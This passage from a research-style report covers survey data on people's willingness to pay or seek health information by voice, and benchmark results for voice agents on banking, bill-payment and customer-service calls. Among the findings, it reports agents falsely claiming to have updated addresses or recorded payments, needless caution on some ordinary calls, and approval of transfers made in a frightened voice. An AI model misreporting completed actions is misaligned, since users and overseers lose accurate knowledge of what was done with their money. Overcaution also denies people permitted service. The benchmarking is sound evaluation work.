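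| Most important reason for not using voice | Share |
|---|---|
| No suitable device, app or voice option | 28% |
| Less convenient, slower, harder, less fun or less effective without a screen | 27% |
| Gets things wrong or does not understand commands | 18% |
| Distrust of the device, app or provider | 17% |
| Greater risk of stolen personal data | 4% |
| Other | 6% |

More than half of these people either had no means of paying by voice or saw no advantage in it. Far fewer feared errors, and very few feared data theft. Yet security is the main concern in surveys about payment. Besides the 74% in TNS's survey, there is Paysafe's finding that only 37% trusted their financial information to be secure when they used voice technology. Paysafe's *Why don’t shoppers trust voice-activated payments* describes the same 37% differently, as the share who thought their data was *as* secure with a smart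 home device as in ordinary online shopping.

Part of the contrast is real, since a thief gains more from a bank account than from a playlist. But the questions also differ. People can easily say yes when a pollster asks whether security concerns would stop them from paying by voice, even if they never wanted to pay that way. PYMNTS instead made people choose between security and thirteen other answers.

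PYMNTS asked people to imagine voice technology as smart and reliable as a person. In that case, 63% would prefer voice to other methods for certain tasks, but more than a third would not. Although such an assistant would still make some mistakes, accuracy was probably not the obstacle for many in that second group.

Most people still don't find voice the easiest way to use AI, even now that they can talk to chatbots. In the survey of 2,261 US consumers used for PYMNTS's *Nobody's Talking*, 18% said voice prompts on a phone were the easiest way to use generative AI and 14% named smart speakers, while touchscreens were the overall favourite. PYMNTS suggested that people may dislike talking to machines in public, which would matter even more if they had to say an amount or a PIN aloud.

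Many people also want to decide for themselves when AI gets involved. In March 2026, PYMNTS asked 2,111 US adults whether they preferred AI that they activate themselves or AI that offers information unprompted. Among those who preferred to activate it, 74% wanted to keep control over when AI was involved, 56% didn't want it monitoring their activity or data, and only 20% doubted that it would get things right (PYMNTS, *The New AI Handshake*, 2026). The question was not about money, where a mistake costs more. In Forrester's survey of autonomous payments, respondents repeatedly raised worries about errors and who would be liable for them, as well as loss of control, distrust of the agent's decisions, and data security. They expected the AI platform to be held responsible for a mistaken purchase, though the law may not require that.

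Even people who refuse because they fear an error do not necessarily undertrust the assistant. Someone who correctly puts its accuracy at 99% should still refuse the unchecked $200 transfer to Anna, for which the threshold was 99.75%. None of these surveys asked respondents to estimate the error rate, so the results can't distinguish that person from someone who wrongly believes that the assistant fails half the time.

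Low use may also just reflect habit. Apple Pay has clear advantages in security and speed, and the user confirms each payment, but Forrester notes that it took more than a decade for one in four US online adults to report buying something with it in the previous three months.

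## How willing people are to use a voice assistant for health

About a third of American adults ask AI chatbots about their health, and a quarter use them to work out what is causing a symptom. Pollsters rarely record whether people type or speak these questions, so the share who ask aloud is unknown. Smaller studies of voice assistants suggest that people mostly use them to look up health information and interpret symptoms, and hardly ever to plan treatment.

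Most health surveys ask whether people have consulted software, while most of the payment surveys asked whether people would let it act for them. Asking Alexa about a rash is closer to asking it to compare prices than to letting it pay, because the person still decides what to do with the answer.

### How many people ask AI about their health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, based on a June survey of 3,488 people. But in a survey that February, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 20% said they used chatbots to get medical advice. Overall chatbot use rose only from 49% to 51% between the two surveys (Pew Research Center, 2026), so most of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.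 Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of that as medical advice.

KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. A second KFF poll (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% used AI for this at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) gives the highest estimate, but its publisher, Merck Manuals, offers its own AI search tool. YouGov asked 2,494 adults in July where they had first turned for health information in the past three months, and 8% named AI tools, compared with 24% for search engines and 22% for healthcare professionals. None of these polls separates voice from text.

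### From looking up a fact to choosing a treatment

The table sorts health tasks roughly by how serious their consequences could be. The voice figures come from a survey of 300 adult users of voice assistants, reported in *Healthcare Voice AI Assistants* (Zhan, Abdi and colleagues, 2024).

| Task | US adults who use AI for it, typed or spoken (2026) | Voice-assistant users who use the assistant for it |
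|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact | 22% about a doctor's diagnosis, 22% about treatments (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 23.7%, about an illness or drug |
| Book an appointment | no figure | no figure |
| Monitor and manage a chronic disease | no figure | 3% |
| Judge symptoms | 25% (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 21% |
| Decide whether to see a doctor | 15% (Kikuchi and colleagues), 16% (KFF) | no figure |
| Decide on treatment | 19%, to understand and compare options (KFF) | 1%, for a treatment plan |

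People use AI to judge symptoms about as often as they use it to look up facts, so use does not fall steadily as the stakes rise. Treatment plans are the only rare use among voice users, and this is weak evidence of unwillingness because assistants at the time offered few such plans. The categories also hide large differences in stakes, since asking what ibuprofen is and asking how much to give a child both count as looking up a fact. Merck Manuals groups questions about dosage and side effects together, at 26%.

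Zhan and colleagues give two figures for the share of participants who had used an assistant for health, 49% and 30.7%. The 49% equals the sum of the figures for all the tasks on their list, and some participants named more than one task, so it probably counts some people more than once. The 30.7% is the better estimate of the share of people who had used an assistant for health.

Polls have rarely covered bookings or medicine reminders, although these are among the few health functions Amazon lists for its speakers. The closest evidence is about calendars and reminders in general. For *Exploring the Utility of Digital Voice Assistants for Primary Care Patients*, Rajan, Furgal and colleagues (2025) surveyed 218 patients at three Michigan clinics between September 2019 and March 2021. Of the 152 who had used a voice assistant, 40% managed a schedule or calendar with it and 51% set timers.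 *Longitudinal Coadaptation of Older Adults With Wearables and Voice-Activated Virtual Assistants*, a review, lists reminders and alarms among older people's most frequent uses, along with music, general searches and casual conversation.

People seem to regard booking as less sensitive than diagnosis. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,737 adults, 56% wanted a healthcare provider to tell them if it used AI to schedule appointments, 64% if it used AI to order prescription refills and 81% if it used AI to make a diagnosis. However, the survey asked about AI used by providers, so the results may not apply to a patient's own voice assistant.

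The stakes matter more clearly when people choose between a machine and a person. In *AI Hesitancy and Acceptability* (2024), Wu, Summers and colleagues surveyed 888 people through a British diabetes website in early 2023, most of them 55 or older. The survey gave Alexa and Siri as examples of chatbots. To talk about general health, 81% preferred a person, but only 46% did for collecting symptoms, and 44% didn't mind. About 46% would record their symptoms by voice, and 41% would let an app analyse their voice to diagnose possible problems. Many people would apparently let a machine record their symptoms without being confident in its advice, since only 11% believed that chatbots could give accurate medical advice and 59% were unsure.

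### What predicts trust in a health assistant

Zhan and colleagues also studied why some people trust voice assistants with their health more than others do. They recruited 355 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and removed 43 who failed an attention check and 12 who gave the same answer throughout. Among the 300 who remained, 65% were under 35 and only three were 65 or older.

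The participants read a description of healthcare voice assistants, then rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements covered trust in such an assistant, intention to use one, and twelve factors that might affect trust. The researchers fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, in which the twelve factors predict trust and trust predicts intention.

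| Factor | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.277 |
| Privacy risk | −0.173 |
| Credibility of the content | +0.159 |
| Security risk | −0.138 |
| Openness to new technology | +0.111 |
| Quality compared with a health professional | +0.107 |
| Human-like qualities | +0.076 |
| Effort needed | −0.064 |
| Familiarity, attachment to technology, social influence, risk of replacing professionals | not significant |

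If the other factors are equal, a person who scores one standard deviation higher on usefulness scores 0.277 standard deviations higher on trust. Together the factors explained 84% of the variation in trust. Trust had a coefficient of 0.737 for intention and explained 54% of the variation in intention.

Attitudes are rarely that predictable, and the 84% is probably due partly to the method. All the answers came from one questionnaire, and a person who likes the idea of a health assistant will tend to agree with every favourable statement about it. Trust is also the only predictor of intention in the main model. Usefulness correlates with intention almost as strongly (0.69) as trust does (0.74), so some people may intend to use an assistant because it would be useful. The study did not track whether people went on to use one.

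In a survey by Wu and colleagues, worry about privacy had no significant effect on how likely people were to use a health chatbot. This is compatible with the other result, because their regression compares people with equal trust in chatbots and so would miss any effect that privacy worries have by lowering trust.

In written comments, 22% of Zhan and colleagues' participants said they did not expect assistants to replace doctors, and some wanted a doctor to check the assistant's decisions. Participants trusted Britain's National Health Service to develop a health assistant far more than they trusted Google or Apple, and they trusted Amazon least. One participant did not want to discuss "personal issues that Amazon employees could hear".

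### Using an answer without trusting it

People often use health answers that they don't trust. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which 27 people in the eastern US thought aloud while searching with Google, ChatGPT and Alexa. They all looked up whether the herb St John's wort works against depression, and then a question of their own, such as whether to take two antibiotics after skipping one.

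Seventeen of the 27 participants said they would not normally ask Alexa health questions. Eight found short spoken answers convenient for low-stakes questions or simple tasks. Most native English speakers ignored Alexa's voice and read the screen instead. Eleven participants thought Alexa's sources were poor. None of the participants ended their search at Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, and five said they skipped them.

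ChatGPT did better, and 23 people liked something about its format or speed, although two-thirds were concerned that it cited no sources. Fifteen said they used information from AI tools if it helped them investigate further, even though many doubted the tools were trustworthy. This is reasonable, since people can tolerate many more errors in a lead they intend to check than in an answer they will act on. Participants also said they would check more if the problem was serious. However, most of them had degrees, the researchers recruited them through loose acquaintances, and they tried the version of Alexa that came before Alexa+.

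*Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026) reports similar caution among 475 Saudi adults with diabetes or high blood pressure. The study covered chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and did not separate voice from text. While 67% felt comfortable relying on a chatbot alongside professional care, only 45% trusted its medical information. 55% used it to check health claims they had seen online. People who found it useful for checking also trusted it more (a coefficient of 0.39), but a survey at one point in time can't show which came first. Alzghaibi recruited through WhatsApp and Facebook support groups, whose members are probably more at ease online than other patients.

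Many people who ask AI about their health also see a clinician. In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. Young people were less likely to do so. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about physical health, and more than half of them (21% of the age group) had not followed up.

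*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards, but 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. The question's wording, a provider "you otherwise would have seen", excludes people who never meant to go (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit. That doesn't fit their finding that only a quarter of adults have used AI for health, because 14% of a quarter of about 265 million adults is roughly 9 million.

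A patient who sees a doctor after using a chatbot isn't necessarily checking its answer. The appointment may have been made weeks earlier, and the patient may never mention the chatbot. Someone who asked about vitamins may have no reason to call a doctor. The same two polls, neither of which separates voice from text, also measured trust. KFF found that 69% of people who used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, whereas Gallup found that 33% of recent users trusted it and 4% trusted it strongly. Another third of Gallup's users chose a neutral answer. If they would have told KFF that they trusted AI "a fair amount", the two polls nearly agree.

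### The people who need voice most, and the cost of undertrust

People who struggle with screens, keyboards or small print benefit most from a voice assistant, so under the delegation formula they can accept more errors from it.

Yet blind and partially sighted people do not necessarily use voice assistants more than others do. In the Michigan survey, 39.0% of patients with visual disabilities had never used one, compared with 24.6% of other patients. Of those with visual disabilities, 42% had unmet vision-related needs. Distrust may not explain the difference in use, since Rajan and colleagues did not adjust for age, and some patients may never have had anyone show them how to use an assistant. Among all the patients who had never used one, 57% said they would or might in future.

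The evidence is weaker for people with limited use of their hands. In the same survey, 45.0% of assistant users with physical disabilities relied on the assistant for everyday needs, compared with 34.9% of other users, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physical disability category also included many conditions that don't affect the hands.

Research on people with low literacy is even scarcer, and education level is only a rough proxy for literacy. *Smart Speaker–Based Applications to Support Social Connectedness in Older Adult Residents*, a 2026 study, involved 29 older people in affordable housing. Twenty had no education beyond high school and 12 had never used the internet. Thirteen already used a smart speaker, including two who had never used the internet. This shows that a speaker can reach some people whom websites have not, though two people are too few to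 support a broader conclusion.

The 2025 review *Exploring the Role of Voice Assistants in Managing Noncommunicable Diseases* describes a study in which 79% of people with intellectual disabilities enjoyed using voice assistants but 41% needed frequent help. In another study it covers, 66.7% of heart patients were willing to use voice technology, and those who had faced barriers to getting care were more ready to use it.

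*Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* (Dino, Leinbach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies and found reports of better medicine routines, easier daily living and less loneliness. Many of these studies had only 11 to 20 participants, and most involved healthy people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 24% own a smart speaker, compared with 41% of those aged 30 to 49, according to Radio Ink's *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds*. Dino and colleagues list privacy worries, cost, technical trouble and lack of digital skills as barriers. Of these, only privacy has much to do with trust, and that worry is about how the company uses data, not whether reminders will sound on time.

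These studies show what non-users may be missing, but not how many of them stay away because they underrate the assistant. An example with assumed numbers shows how much a non-user could lose. Suppose a woman takes one pill a day and forgets one day in ten, or about 36 pills a year. An assistant would remind her correctly 95% of the time, and she always takes the pill when reminded. If she also keeps trying to remember by herself, she will miss about two pills a year. If she stops trying and misses every pill for which the reminder fails, she will miss about 18. If she refuses the assistant because it sometimes fails, she will therefore miss between 18 and 34 more pills a year than if she used it. Reminders are an unusually favourable case, though, because a missed reminder usually leaves her no worse off than before, while a wrong answer about a dose can injure her.

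Undertrust can also harm people who have no doctor to ask. In KFF's first poll, 19% of those who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. The share was 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. In Gallup's survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, though this is self-reported and some of the problems may not have been real.

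### Why health may differ from money

People may need less trust to ask a health question than to order a payment. This may be because someone who asks about a cough spends nothing and can ignore the answer, while a payment puts money at risk as soon as the assistant acts. Only the point about cost has direct survey support. In YouGov's poll, 30% of Americans named free or cheap access as an advantage of AI for health information.

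Errors in health advice are also slower to appear than payment errors. A payment to the wrong person shows up on a bank statement, but bad advice about diet may take months to do harm, and the user gets no similar record of it. Many minor illnesses clear up by themselves, so someone who follows useless advice about a sore throat will often get better and credit the assistant. Gallup found that 11% of recent users believed AI had given them unsafe advice, but people can only report the mistakes they recognise.

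If this is right, many people will consult AI about their health without trusting it much, and experience will do little to correct those who trust it too much. Gallup's figures fit the first prediction, but they fit equally well if people check the answers elsewhere, as Wardle and colleagues' participants did. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by recording what people do after each answer.

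Having to speak aloud may also make people less willing to ask about health. In KFF's first poll, 36% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up such topics privately. One participant in Wardle and colleagues' study wanted to find out where to get tested for a sexually transmitted infection, a question that is easier to type into a phone than to ask a smart speaker when others can hear.

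## How reliably voice agents complete account and payment tasks

The best voice agents now complete about 85% of the tasks in a test of spoken customer service, up from 30% in August 2025. In harder tests that include banking and bill payments, the best systems complete fewer than half of the tasks. All these tests use speech, unlike most of the surveys about willingness. But they test voice agents that developers build on models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, not Alexa+ or Siri as customers use them.

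Even 85% is well below the 98% to 99.75% at which the $200 transfer to Anna was worth delegating. The comparison is rough because a failed test call does not always mean lost money.

### How a test call works

In these tests, one program plays the customer and another is the voice agent. The testers give the customer program a name, an account and a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address. A language model writes the customer's words and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The agent receives those words only as audio. It also has a written company policy and tools for looking up accounts and changing orders in an invented company's database. When the call ends, the testers' software compares the database with the state it should be in.

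*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used 278 tasks of this kind, taken from an existing test for text chatbots: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. The agent must also tell the customer whatever the task requires. There is no partial credit, so an agent that exchanges the puzzle but leaves the old address in place fails the task.

The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly on a single attempt. It doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again, so researchers measure consistency with Pass^3, the share of tasks completed correctly on all of three attempts. Suppose two agents both have a Pass@1 of 50%. One always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, so its Pass^3 is also 50%, and customers could learn which tasks to give it. The other has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so customers couldn't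 rely on it for any of them, and its Pass^3 is only 12.5% (0.5 cubed).

Researchers often estimate Pass^3 from more than three attempts. If an agent passes a task in four out of five attempts, four of the ten possible groups of three attempts contain no failure. The task then counts as 40% towards Pass^3, compared with 80% towards Pass@1.

### Which step failed

Ray and colleagues tested three voice models on clean and realistic calls, both with telephone-quality sound. The clean calls had American voices and no background noise. The realistic calls added other accents, noise, gaps in the audio, coughs and interruptions. The table gives Pass@1 for each kind of call, next to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same tasks in text.

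| Tasks | GPT-5, text | OpenAI voice, clean / realistic | xAI voice, clean / realistic | Google voice, clean / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 71% / 45% | 48% / 39% | 45% / 30% |
| Airline | 83% | 48% / 40% | 46% / 36% | 28% / 30% |
| Telecoms | 90% | 28% / 21% | 58% / 40% | 20% / 18% |
| All | 85% | 49% / 35% | 51% / 38% | 31% / 26% |

The best voice agent scored 34 points below GPT-5 even on clean calls, so noise and accents explain only part of the shortfall. Much of the gap on clean calls probably comes from GPT-5's ability to work through a problem before it answers. GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't do this, scored 54%, only three points above the best voice agent on clean audio.

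*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of mishearing spoken computer commands more directly. It gave the same agent either a written command or a recording of a person speaking it, usually transcribed by a speech recogniser. An agent built on Google's Gemini completed 62% of tasks from text and between 55% and 59% from speech. Mishearing therefore lowered that agent's completion rate by a few percentage points, far less than the difficulty of the tasks themselves did.

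In customer service, however, mishearing a name can prevent a voice agent from doing anything else, because it must verify the customer first. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls from the τ-Voice tests and found that this verification was the main obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out letter by letter. Other agents forgot part of a request. One said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. On the tasks that most voice agents failed even with clean audio, the reviewers attributed 13 of 43 failures to the agent's reasoning and 10 to its transcription. The simulated customer caused some of the remaining failures.

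These failures would cost a real customer very different amounts. If an agent cannot verify the customer, no money moves and the customer loses only time. If it falsely claims to have paid a bill, the customer may owe a late fee, and if it pays the wrong person, the customer may lose the whole sum. The test counts each of these as one failed task, whereas the delegation formula put the loss from an error at the full $200. A Pass@1 of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of payments would go to the wrong person.

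Accents hurt some systems much more than others. When Ray and colleagues added only accents to the clean retail calls, xAI's score fell from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The accented voices were synthetic, so Ray and colleagues treat these results as indicative. If real accents have a similar effect, an average success rate could badly mislead customers whose accents the system handles poorly. They could overtrust an agent even if the same level of trust would be right for other customers.

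### Progress since March

Voice agents have improved quickly since that study. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a post by the company behind the test, puts the best score at 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. The largest single gain, 29 points, came from Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, an xAI model that reasons before it acts. In October, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, cited these scores from the public leaderboard, including one for their own system:

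| System | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 2 | 42.4% |
| xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67.3% |
| Jarvis | 69.2% |
| Pine Voice Preview | 75.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% |

These scores appear to be for realistic audio, because the leaderboard's figures for older models match Ray and colleagues' realistic-audio results. The top score has since risen again. In November, *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cited 84.7% for GPT-Live-1, about the same as the best text models Sierra used for comparison.

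In each of the three highest-scoring systems in the table, a fast voice model keeps the conversation going while a slower model reasons and calls the tools. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 can hand difficult work to GPT-6 Astra or another text model, and the company first introduced it in ChatGPT. Its benchmark results are therefore among those most closely tied to an assistant that consumers use.

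Dividing the work between a voice model and a slower background model creates a new way to fail. The customer may change a request while the background model is still working on it, and the model might then act on an outdated order number. Jarvis numbers each version of a request and checks that the version is still current before acting. When Wang and colleagues kept both models the same and switched only the coordinating software to Jarvis, the number of completed tasks rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. With two other voice models, though, Jarvis completed only 38 and 33 tasks, so good coordination can't make up for every weakness.

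A study by He and colleagues tested how well voice agents cope when users change their requests partway through a conversation. It compared five commercial systems, including GPT-Live-1, on everyday requests about cooking, travel, shopping and running a household. The user made five requests at once, then added one, withdrew one or asked for one result first. The best agent delivered every result the user still wanted in only 55% of these cases. When the user interrupted an agent while it was reporting results, four of the five left out at least 23% of the information on average. Someone paying several bills in one conversation might therefore never hear that one payment had failed.

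### Banking calls and misheard credentials

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) gives the most detailed results on banking. The study ran 3,825 conversations with five voice systems in six settings: banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and guiding a pedestrian through a city. Each setting except pedestrian guidance had 27 scenarios, and each system attempted every scenario five times over a simulated noisy phone line. To pass, an agent had to leave the database in the right state and usually also had to take certain actions or say certain things, depending on the scenario.

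The table shows results for four of the systems. The last column is the word error rate for spoken credentials, such as account numbers, in the five settings with phone calls.

| System | Pass@1, all settings | Pass^3, all settings | Errors in spoken credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 49.0% | about 26% | 14.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.3% | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 39.8% | 16.5% | 15.5% |
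| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 18.8% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

The fifth system, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, completed 1.1% of tasks. It made no tool calls in about half of its phone conversations.

Banking was especially hard. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67.4% of the travel tasks but only 20.0% of the banking tasks. Gemini completed 20.7% of the banking tasks and the mini model 12.6%. Grok did best, but it succeeded at least once in three attempts on only 51% of the scenarios. Scores were low partly because the banking calls test judgement about financial crime. Some callers make plausible, sympathetic requests that should make a bank employee suspicious. Few people paying an electricity bill would make such requests.

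GPT-Realtime-2.1 left the bank's database in the right state on 69% of calls, more than three times the share it completed successfully. In the calls that failed despite a correct database, it had skipped a required action or said the wrong thing. An agent can also leave the database correct by doing nothing when it should refuse a request. A company that advertised only the 69% figure would therefore make its agent look far more capable than it was.

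The healthcare calls were about access to records and claims, not medical advice. Grok and GPT-Realtime-2.1 each completed just over half of them, Gemini 37.8% and the mini model 7.4%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed all three attempts 24.4% of the time. One successful call with such an agent is not good evidence that it can handle the next one, especially in a different department.

Across all five systems, the agents got about one spoken credential in six wrong. If an agent had a 17.1% chance of mishearing each credential and a bank asked for three, the agent would get all three right at the first attempt 57% of the time (0.829 cubed). Customers can repeat themselves, so the final failure rate would be lower.

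People cannot tell from how a voice agent sounds whether it completes tasks well. On an automatic rating of sound quality from 1 to 5, all five systems scored between 3.13 and 3.40. The two OpenAI models sounded almost equally good, yet the full-size model completed 2.3 times as many tasks as the mini. Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring coughs and remarks meant for someone else, but this was easy for it because it seldom took any action.

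The order of the systems is more reliable than their exact percentages. When Bhosale and colleagues kept GPT-Realtime-2.1 as the agent and changed only the language model that wrote the customer's words, the agent's success rate ranged from 27% to 58%. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a secondhand report, gives Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 a τ-Voice score of 52.1% in a run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That is 15 points below its leaderboard score, and differences between testers may also explain this gap.

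### Bills that only seem paid

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, September 2026) presents the test closest to household payments. In its 100 calls to an electricity company, customers question bills, make payments, arrange instalments or switch to paperless billing, with two to four requests per call. Meyer and colleagues tested fourteen voice systems three times on each call, and completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 44.7%. xAI's Grok Voice had the highest rate, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Live reached 40.1% and GPT-Live-1 reached 39.2%.

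In 99.0% of calls, the agents neither used nor revealed account information before verifying the caller, but they made exactly the right changes to the account in only 54.8%. Street noise in the background did no measurable harm, but a television cut the average completion rate from 38.7% to 8.6%.

The simulated customers declared their goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls had failed. A customer who hears "your payment is recorded" can't tell whether the agent recorded the right amount, or anything at all. Real people might be more suspicious than a program, but on the phone they would have no more information. They may count failures as successes and trust the agent more after each one, which makes experience an even worse guide to reliability than the earlier arithmetic suggested.

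### What the agent hears besides the words

A database check would count a transfer as a success even if the account holder had ordered it under threat. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four voice systems on such a case in June. Each system played a bank officer confirming a transfer of $8,400. The customer authorised it in the same words, either calmly or in a frightened voice. The officer should pass a frightened customer's case to other staff, because the customer may be acting under duress.

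The four systems approved 19 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice and all 20 requested in a calm one. But when Bartelds and colleagues played the recordings and asked whether the speaker sounded frightened, three of the four reliably said yes.

Telling the systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded helped little. With that instruction, GPT Realtime 2 escalated three of five transfers requested in a frightened voice, but also three of five requested in a calm one. A stricter instruction forbade the systems to act on the words alone when the voice signalled distress or coercion. They then escalated 15 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice and still approved 16 of the 20 requested in a calm one. These rates are rough, because each system received only five synthetic calls per condition. But a bank would have to accept some delay for nervous customers in return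 for stopping more transfers made under threat.

Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested the same weakness on a larger scale in September. The test, VoxParity, has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. In each scenario, the words stay the same while the sound changes what the agent should do. For instance, if a debtor is sobbing while offering to pay "forty dollars today", the agent should switch to a hardship review instead of taking the payment.

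When the sound of a call indicated a need for protection, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. A system that only read a transcript did so 58% of the time, so access to the sound helped somewhat. The 28 systems were needlessly cautious in 12% of ordinary calls. Mangla also tested whether switching from text to audio improved each system's actions more than it improved those of the transcript-reading system. Only 11 of the 23 systems that could take this test passed.

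The leading systems responded much better to panic than to quieter signs of trouble. When they recognised acute alarm in a caller's voice, they followed the caller's words in only 6% of cases, compared with 52% when they recognised a quieter state such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech. The quieter signs may matter more for payments, since a person who is drunk or confused can calmly agree to a transfer they would otherwise refuse. Nearly all of the systems' advantage over the transcript reader came from scenarios whose instructions stated the relevant rule, so a bank that wants its agent to stop such a transfer should state the rule in the agent's instructions.

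### One payment a week for a year

Even a low error rate per payment can make at least one error likely over a year. If an assistant gets 98% of weekly payments right and errors are independent, the chance that all 52 payments in a year succeed is 0.98 to the 52nd power, or about 35%. At 99.75%, the threshold for the unchecked transfer to Anna, that chance is 88%. To reach 90%, the assistant would have to get about 99.8% of payments right.

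Real errors are not independent, however. In Bhosale and colleagues' banking calls, GPT-Realtime-2.1 had a Pass@1 of 20.0%. If each attempt had independently had a 20% chance of success, its Pass^3 would have been 0.8%, but it was 6.3%. The agent handled some scenarios fairly consistently and repeatedly failed others. The same was true of all the systems that seriously attempted the phone tasks.

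Clustering of this kind raises the chance of a faultless year above 35%, but it also concentrates the errors on fewer people. An assistant that always got one payee in fifty wrong, perhaps because of an unusual name, and made no other mistakes would also average 98% if people paid all fifty equally often. An owner who never paid that person would have a faultless year, while one whose weekly payment went to them would see every payment fail. The second owner could learn to make that payment by hand if they noticed the first mistake.

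### Is "pay my phone bill" easier?

Many of these simulated calls are harder than what people ask of an assistant at home. Someone who says "pay my phone bill" is making a single request. The assistant may already have the company on file, and the company can supply the amount due. If the phone is unlocked, the assistant doesn't need to take down an account number over a bad line. The benchmarks may therefore make consumer assistants look worse than they are.

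There is good evidence that voice agents find single requests easier. While building their test, Meyer and colleagues tried a reference agent, which passed 94 of 112 calls with one request (84%) but only 27 of 106 calls with four (25%). The best results are in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used recordings of 12 people making short requests in their own words, with natural pauses and "um"s. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime succeeded on 96% of the finance requests and Gemini Live 3.1 on 92%.

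But these results don't show that an assistant is ready to make unchecked payments. The finance requests included converting currencies and changing the account used for automatic payments, but not sending money to a person. The test also had only about 25 finance recordings. One failure in 25 is compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 99.9%, so the test can't show whether GPT-Realtime succeeds even 98% of the time.

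Short requests also become difficult when people correct themselves. If a user says "send Anna 200, no, 100 dollars", the assistant must discard the first amount. In Lin and colleagues' study, GPT-Realtime succeeded on 59% of requests with such corrections, and no other system reached 50%. Even a single request can be difficult over the phone. In Bhosale and colleagues' single-request calls, Grok completed 68% and GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 64%, although those callers still had to deal with a noisy line and a company's rules.

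These tasks can also be harder in a home than in a test. Ray and colleagues note that their simulated customers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memories. A real user may be across the room from the smart speaker and may have forgotten which of two credit cards is nearly at its limit.

The customer-service scores probably understate how often an assistant would complete one simple payment for a user who has already signed in. The single-request results make a success rate above 85% plausible for the best current systems, but they can't show whether the rate is 95% or 99.75%, and that difference matters for an unchecked $200 transfer.

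Better evidence would have to come from finished assistants. Lin and colleagues and Chiba and colleagues used real human speech, and He and colleagues used everyday requests, but all three studies tested components or developer versions. A finished assistant adds a wake word, saved payees, spending limits and confirmations, which can prevent some errors and introduce others. Amazon, Apple and Google could count how many voice payments their customers cancel, repeat or dispute, though those counts would miss errors that customers never noticed.

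## How accurate spoken health answers are and what people do with them

A correct answer to a health question can still lead to harm, because the person who hears it decides what to do next. In a 2018 experiment with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, people chose a potentially harmful action in 49 of the 168 tasks in which they reached a decision. Language models have since become much better at medicine, but that doesn't automatically help the people who consult them. In a British experiment with typed chatbots, the models named a relevant illness 95% of the time when they had all the facts, but people using the same models did so only about a third of the time.

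For a payment, the success rate p in the delegation formula depends mostly on how well the assistant recognizes the order and carries it out. For a health question, p also depends on whether the person mentions the relevant facts, understands the answer and acts on it sensibly. An audit in which a researcher reads out a clear, complete question and grades the reply measures only the assistant's contribution to p.

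### What the older assistants heard and answered

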